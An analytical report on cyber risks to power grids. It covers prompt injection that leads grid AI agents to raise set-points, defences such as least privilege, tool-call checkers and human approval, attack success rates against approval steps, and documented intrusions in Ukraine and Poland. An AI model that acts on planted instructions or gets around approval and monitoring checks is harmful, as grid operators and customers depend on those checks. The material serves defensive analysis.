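Monitoring that looks for intruders may catch a stolen login because it is used from an unusual location or at an unusual time, but it has little to detect when a misdirected agent sends a command from its own authorised account, in the correct format and during its normal work. Legitimate access is also useful to AI on the attacking side. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that agents in an isolated laboratory found already authenticated sessions to industrial equipment.

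The agent can also give a plausible reason for a recommendation based on planted text or a false number. Choi and colleagues suggest that operators could understand a recommendation by reading the messages that led to it. Those messages may expose a mistake in reasoning, but the model wrote them after reading the false input. "Demand is 1 megawatt, so a cap of 3.4 keeps the voltage within limits" looks equally sound whether or not the meter is working.

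Investigators would need the full text that the model received, including each document as it stood at the time, and every tool call and result. Re-running the agent once might not identify the cause, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. Investigators could instead run the agent repeatedly with and without the suspect note. If the agent raised the cap in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 2 of 20 without it, the note would be the likely cause.

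Asking an agent to look out for planted instructions is not enough. Ying and colleagues found that agents could often recognise such text when asked about it directly, but still acted on it while using tools.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the rights its task requires. An agent that summarises maintenance reports, for example, does not need a tool that changes set-points.

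If an agent must issue commands, the software that carries them out can limit them to a set range. On the feeder, a cap of 3 megawatts keeps the voltage within the ceiling as long as customers use at least 0.5 megawatts. If demand never falls below that level, the owner could let the agent choose any cap up to 3 megawatts and require a person to set anything higher. Then neither a planted note nor a false live reading could make the agent cause an overvoltage. Some solar output would be lost on days when a higher cap would be safe, and an attacker could still lower the cap and waste power.

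Such limits should not depend on how the agent describes its actions. In NRT-Bench, fixed rules assign each action a level of authority based on its type, the equipment it affects and the state of the plant, so an agent cannot pass off a serious action as routine. This approach also fits the official advice to keep language models away from safety decisions.

Another approach uses one component to read outside documents and a separate one to issue commands. The first returns only fixed fields, such as a date or an equipment number, and the second never sees the documents, so a planted sentence has no direct route to the controls. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this kind of isolation can severely reduce an agent's usefulness on complex tasks. For instance, a contractor's explanation of why a line must stay out of service may not fit any field. The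 fields can also still carry false numbers.

AgentVisor, proposed by Ying and colleagues, is less restrictive. The agent may read anything, but a separate language model checks each tool call before it runs. This model receives the standing instructions, the user's request and a cleaned record of earlier steps, but not the outside documents. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, the action serves the user's request and the inputs match what the user specified. In tests on general tasks, including banking and travel, AgentVisor reduced the attacks' average success rate to 0.65 per cent and made the agent only slightly less useful.

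The defence made less difference against text planted in documents than that figure might suggest, because six of the seven attack methods succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of those cases even without it. The seventh succeeded in 45 per cent. When the checker rejects a tool call, the agent gets one chance to revise it, and the revised call runs without another check. A grid company would probably want to change this, since an unchecked call may be tolerable when it sends an email but hardly when it operates a circuit breaker.

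AgentVisor compares an action with a request but does not calculate what the action would do to the grid. A power-flow simulation can calculate the effect, but Xia found that a safety check adds little assurance when it relies on the same corrupted data as the agent.

### What human approval can and cannot catch

An operator is well placed to notice an action that does not match the request, such as a proposed set-point change when the operator asked for a summary. For this check to work, the operator has to see the exact command, since the agent's description of it might be wrong, and any later change to the command should require new approval.

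An operator who looks at the same faulty meter as the agent will see nothing wrong with a cap of 3.4 megawatts. Approval also comes late in the process. Choi and colleagues list what operators normally do before anyone recommends an action: they gather measurements, interpret them, ask why they are unusual, consider what could happen next and find the relevant procedure. If the agent does this work, the operator must either accept its conclusion or repeat the steps and lose much of the time saved. A reasonable compromise might be to repeat them only for actions that could disconnect customers or damage equipment.

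A series of small changes can also break the voltage limit. With demand at 1 megawatt, each 0.1-megawatt increase in the cap raises the voltage by 0.2 percentage points. If the cap starts at 3 megawatts, five increases bring the voltage to its limit and a sixth exceeds it. An operator who judged each request by its size might approve all six, so the approval screen should show the total change and the predicted voltage.

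Operators have the least time to check an agent's proposals when the grid is under the most stress. Choi and colleagues estimate that during the Texas winter storm of 2021, operators could have received more than 100,000 alarms a day, or roughly 70 a minute, compared with about 1,000 a day normally. An attacker who could choose the timing would do well to wait for such a day, when operators also most want the agent's help.

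These experiments did not measure how often a real operator would approve a bad proposal. In NRT-Bench's fresh sessions, attacks that tried to get around the approval step succeeded 38 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 49 per cent against Claude Haiku. But the supervisor was a set of fixed rules. A human operator, unlike those rules, can get tired but can also telephone a substation to check a reading.

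## Recorded takeovers of grid control interfaces

In the best-documented cyberattacks that have cut off customers' electricity, the intruders issued the harmful commands themselves or left malware to do it, whereas the attacks on language-model crews relied on getting a model to issue them.

### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an update from the US government's industrial security team, ICS-CERT, draws on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations. Several people operated the breakers from outside, using either ordinary remote-administration tools or remote copies of the control software. They had valid logins, which they obtained "via unknown means", according to the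 update.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's security centre, E-ISAC, and the training institute SANS, concludes that the intruders caused the outage by using the control software directly. The malware found on the companies' computers, which early reports had blamed, only helped them get in or slowed the repairs. Idaho National Laboratory's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) reports more than 50 affected substations and traces the preparations back as far as May 2014.

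Staff at one company watched intruders move a cursor across a control-room screen and open breakers. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that the intruders were also able to "blind system dispatchers", the people who direct the network. They wiped computers, disabled devices that carried commands to substations and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. Thousands of fake calls to one company's call centre kept customers from reporting outages. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, but two months later they were still running their networks under constraints.

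In July 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors. US investigators had been unable to examine the technical evidence independently, but the interviews and documents supported one another.

In December 2016, malware known as Industroyer or CrashOverride sent commands to equipment at a transmission substation near Kyiv. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Malware Reportedly Used in the December 2016 Ukrainian Power* (2017) covers the program, which could address substation equipment in the grid's own communication protocols. Reports at the time put the loss at about 200 megawatts and the outage at a little over an hour. Much less is public about what the operators saw. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included both Ukrainian blackouts, but no trial has tested the evidence.

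The public record for October 2022 is even less detailed. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) describes how Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, tripped substation breakers through the grid's own management software as missiles struck Ukrainian cities. It adds that operators' screens showed nothing obviously wrong, but gives no source for this. It also gives no figures for the customers affected, the megawatts lost or the length of the outage. The article is an opinion piece about military AI, and it calls the 2015 outage "malware-induced", which conflicts with the finding of E-ISAC and SANS.

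### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, states in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that they damaged the substation controllers that send readings to the local network operator and receive its commands. Network operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or 5 per cent of national output. The security company Dragos, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), said some key equipment was beyond repair.

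The same day, an intruder tried to wipe the computers of a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software on the machines blocked the attempt. Suspicious activity there had begun in March, but CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. Its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at about 7 a.m. Staff assumed that a maintenance contractor had made a mistake, so they reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks, according to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Staff told the investigators that someone had switched the controllers to a stopped state and locked them with a password.

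Repairs began at about 7:30, while the intruder was still in the network. Staff restored the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The investigation took more than three months. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* credits the investigation's success to a single router whose older software had kept its event log through a factory reset, though records from the mobile network operator also helped.

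Those records showed that the intruder had come from one of the wind farms. Both sites used the local grid operator's private mobile data network, and a configuration error let any device on it contact any other. One of the plant's controllers still had its default password.

Official statements differ on how dangerous the attack was. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska found that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The British figure is close to the number of heat customers at the large plant, so the UK government may have confused heat with electricity.

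The accounts also disagree about which Russian agency was responsible. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska matched the attackers' servers and routers to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's security service, but could not rule out that Sandworm was also involved. In July 2026, Britain and the EU formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16. CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant, but the route through the wind farm links it closely to the other attacks.

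The United States and a dozen allied countries issued a joint warning on the same day as the British and EU announcement. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack as UK and EU impose* reports that Centre 16 was scanning the internet for devices with default or weak passwords. In May, Poland's domestic intelligence service had described intrusions at water treatment facilities as a direct risk to supply. None of these 2026 warnings describes a new power cut.

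| Attack | Interface taken | What operators saw | Effect | Recovery | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Control-room software, with valid logins | Breakers opening on screen, then failed computers | 225,000 customers | Several hours | US government: Russian state |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Commands to a transmission substation | Little is public | About 200 megawatts | A little over an hour | US charges against Russian officers |
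| Ukraine, October 2022 | Grid management software | Normal screens, by an unsourced account | Outage of unknown size | Unknown | Sandworm, by a secondary account |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Substation controllers | Loss of readings and remote control | No customers; about 1.2 gigawatts out of remote control | Some equipment beyond repair | UK and EU: FSB; Dragos: group overlapping with Sandworm |
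| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Plant controllers | A stoppage that looked like a contractor's error | No customers | Short outage | No formal attribution |

### Has anyone attacked a grid's AI?

None of these accounts names an AI controller as a target or describes poisoned data or an adversarial example in a working grid. The real incidents that Zografopoulos and colleagues cite in their August 2026 report are from Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The *Small Wars Journal* article argues that attacks on AI are coming, but its examples of attacks on working systems are conventional hijackings. As of early October 2026, these sources contain no confirmed case of an attack on AI in a working grid. On the attackers' side, CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of the program that wiped files at a Polish manufacturer on the day of the grid attacks.

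The absence of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Suppose attackers had tampered with grid models five times, and each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of someone recognising and publishing it. The chance of hearing about none of them would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

If each attempt had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public, as a blackout might, the chance of hearing about none of them would be one in 100,000.

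The low figure is plausible. At the smaller Polish plant, a turbine stopped and a national team investigated, yet the attack was still nearly mistaken for a contractor's error. An attack that only made a forecast slightly too low would prompt much less investigation. CERT Polska wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which goes further than EU law requires. Some intruders may also have access they have not yet used. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that a senior US energy official said in March 2026 that the US grid had avoided a large-scale breach, but that hackers had probably already entered some infrastructure companies' networks.

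There are also reasons to think such attacks really are rare. Operators have put few AI systems in direct control, and the intruders in Ukraine and Poland did not need to study a model because they reached equipment with stolen logins and default passwords.

### What a hijacker could do to an AI controller

An attacker with the same access could also interfere with a grid that uses AI. In the feeder example, the attacker could change the controller's settings instead of cancelling its cap. If the attacker raises the voltage limit from 5 to 7 per cent above nominal, the controller still correctly predicts a voltage 6 per cent above nominal but imposes no cap.

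The altered settings would also mislead an investigator, because re-running the controller with them on true readings would again produce no cap, as if someone had poisoned its training data. To detect the change, the investigator would have to compare the settings with a protected copy.

The attacker could also change the controller's objective. A program that solves an optimisation each time it runs might penalise both high voltage and lost solar output, and reducing the voltage penalty would take effect at the next run. A trained reinforcement-learning controller uses its reward only during training, so changing the reward would have no effect until it was trained again.

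An attacker who commands other devices can turn the controller's own reactions against the grid. Suppose the feeder has two batteries of 1 megawatt each. The controller runs one, and an attacker has taken over the other through its vendor's platform. The attacker discharges and charges it in alternate minutes. The controller works out how much outside power disturbed the voltage in the last minute and uses its own battery to cancel that amount. Each megawatt changes the far-end voltage by 2 percentage points:

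| Minute | Attacker's battery (megawatts) | Controller's battery (megawatts) | Change in voltage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +4 |

The controller's correction always arrives a minute late, after the attacker has reversed direction, so the swing is twice as large as it would be with the controller off. A conventional controller with the same delay would have the same effect, but a person might notice the pattern and stop reacting.

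Losing communication can also cause wrong decisions. If a scheduling model had treated missing readings from the Polish farms as zero output, it might have scheduled up to 1.2 gigawatts of generation that the grid did not need. Engineers can prevent this by having the model treat missing readings as unknown and hand over to an operator when too many are missing.

### Platforms that command many devices

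An attacker could swing the output of many batteries at once through a cloud platform, without breaking into each site. Manufacturers use these platforms to maintain inverters and batteries, and companies called optimisers use similar ones to trade the batteries' output for their owners. The login used for trading also controls the batteries' power. Several of these platforms each dispatch hundreds of megawatts across sites with different owners, according to Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*.

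In March 2025 the security company Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in products from three large makers of solar equipment, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some affected the cloud services that manage inverters. The disclosure showed that outsiders could have taken over devices in people's homes, but gave no evidence that anyone had.

A malicious software update could have a similar effect. In one hypothetical training scenario from Sandia National Laboratories (2026), a battery management software company distributes such an update through the cloud. In another, an intruder falsifies a battery's voltage measurements, which could lead to overcharging and fire. Sandia notes that nobody suspects foul play in the real battery accidents at Moss Landing in California.

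Small sites are harder to defend than large power stations. Dragos points out that they are numerous, have tight budgets, need remote access and are often too small for security rules to apply. Many also share a standard configuration, so an attack that works at one site may work at the next. CERT Polska reports that companies commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites.

*Securing Battery Energy Storage Systems from Cyberthreats* (2025), by the economics consultancy Brattle, found that some contracts prevent battery owners from inspecting or monitoring certain components.

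Owners also have too little incentive to pay for security. Brattle estimates that an attack could cost the owner of a 100-megawatt battery in the United States up to $1.2 million in lost revenue. Centrii's *New Modeling Shows 92% Probability of a Major Attack on Texas Battery* (2026), a security vendor's press release, estimates that bringing the Texas fleet up to a recognised security standard would cost between $800 million and $2.8 billion. Spread evenly over about 28,000 megawatts, that is roughly $3 million to $10 million for a 100-megawatt battery. The owner would pay more for security than it is likely to lose in an attack, while most of the damage from a blackout would fall on other people. Actual costs will vary between batteries, but the mismatch is a reason to require better security by law or as a condition of connecting to the grid.

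### Why a hostile swing can look like bad tuning

GRIDLOCK, Centrii's September 2026 analysis, models a coordinated attack on grid batteries. It estimates that an attacker would need about 1,500 one-megawatt units in Texas, or 5.4 per cent of the fleet, and 400 units in Great Britain, or about 29 per cent of a smaller fleet.

Four hundred British units of average size total about 1.9 gigawatts. Rafael Narezzi, Centrii's chief executive, told Help Net Security that Britain can absorb a sudden loss of about 1.8 gigawatts. A swing well beyond that could push the frequency down to 48.8 hertz, where relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers. The Texas figure of 1.5 gigawatts is harder to explain, because it is below the British threshold and Narezzi says the Texan threshold is higher. It would make more sense if the batteries switched from full discharge to full charge, which would double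 the swing to 3 gigawatts.

Such a reversal would not look suspicious in itself. Owners earn money by making batteries respond to frequency in under a second, so a control room would see a valid command from a valid account and a battery doing its normal job. Narezzi suggests looking at timing. A helpful battery adds power when the frequency is low and absorbs it when the frequency is high. If Δ*P* is the change in the battery's output and Δ*f* is the deviation in frequency, then over several cycles of an oscillation

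Σ Δ*P* × Δ*f*

is negative when the battery is calming the oscillation and positive when it is feeding it.

This test shows whether a battery is doing harm, but not whether anyone intended it. The oscillation before the Spanish blackout of April 2025 had a frequency of 0.63 hertz, or about 1.6 seconds per cycle. A battery that responded in the right direction but more than a quarter of a cycle (about 0.4 seconds) late would strengthen such an oscillation even if no attacker were involved. Narezzi therefore also looks for the same behaviour at several sites that have only their dispatch platform in common, with no logged change to their tuning, though a vendor's mistake could also cause this pattern. Investigators would also need fast recordings, because SCADA readings taken every five seconds are too infrequent to capture a 1.6-second cycle.

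Finding the cause of a blackout can be slow. In Spain, an expert panel took eleven months to conclude that oscillations, voltage control and protection settings had caused the blackout, and that there had been no cyberattack. Help Net Security reports that key data were missing for the plants that disconnected first, so the investigators had to estimate what triggered the collapse. After an attack on batteries, the platform and the manufacturer would hold the command records, and the grid operator would have to request them from many private companies.

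GRIDLOCK also puts the probability of a major attack by 2031 at 92 per cent under average security practices, 78 per cent with voluntary improvements and 61 per cent with mandatory certification and regular drills. Help Net Security objects that the simulation is "describing its own inputs at least as much as" the grid. The simulation's 10,000 runs start from assumed rates of successful intrusion and an assumed 15 per cent annual growth in attackers' abilities. Centrii states that all the figures are modelled rather than observed.

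The objection is sound. If the chance of a major attack were the same every year, a 92 per cent chance over five years would require an annual chance of about 40 per cent. An annual chance of 10 per cent would give 41 per cent over five years, and there are no past attacks of this kind to show which annual figure is more accurate. Running the simulation 10,000 times reduces random variation in the result to a fraction of a percentage point, but it cannot correct a wrong assumption.

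The number of batteries an attacker would need is also uncertain. The same document extrapolates from earlier research on a test network to estimate that 11 to 21 2-megawatt units could destabilise a regional grid, but it does not reconcile this with the figure of 1,500 units for Texas. The point about detection is more convincing because it depends on what batteries normally do.

### How the defences did

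**Strong authentication** would have made the recorded attacks harder. In 2015, the remote connections into the Ukrainian control networks appear to have lacked a second login factor, and ten years later the connections into the Polish farms lacked one too. Unique passwords helped at some of the Polish farms, where the operator-screen computer did not have the usual default password. The intruder failed to guess the password and left the computer undamaged. But a login check protects only the entry point where it is used. At the smaller heat plant, the intruder had already entered through the mobile network before twice failing to log in to the main firewall.

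**Separate networks** helped less than their owners probably expected. Many Polish farms had segmented their networks, but the intruder controlled the firewall between the segments. Polish grid operators also require readings and commands to travel over a simple serial link, which makes it harder to reach their control rooms from a farm. CERT Polska describes no attack on those control rooms, so the rule may have worked. However, it did not cover the mobile router's management connection, which the intruder used to reach the heat plant. CERT Polska now advises companies to stop devices on private mobile networks from contacting each other, and to treat any network they cannot inspect as no more trustworthy than the internet.

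The reliability of **local device limits** depends on where they are stored. In Poland, the intruder corrupted the software of some controllers and deleted essential files from protection relays at two sites. A limit stored in such a device could be lost with its software, so the most important limits belong in separate equipment that nobody can reprogram remotely.

A limit must also block harmful commands without blocking useful ones. Operators routinely open breakers, so a rule against it would have stopped Ukrainian operators from doing their jobs. A limit would work better on batteries, whose inverters could respond instantly to the frequency they measure themselves but spread a remote command over a minute. A sudden swing of 1.9 gigawatts in Britain would then become a change of about 32 megawatts per second, giving other plants time to respond. This would have little effect on ordinary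 trading, which rarely needs a battery to reverse within a second.

Operators in Ukraine restored power manually within hours, even though the intruders had sabotaged the control system. Manual recovery would be slower at thousands of unstaffed solar and battery sites. At the Polish heat plant, staff on site and good backups kept the outage short. Companies could preserve more evidence by continuously copying logs to another system, so that resetting a controller does not erase the only record.

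After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Where AI issues set-points, a drill based on this advice would include removing the AI's ability to send commands and then checking that nobody else can still send them through the vendor's platform.
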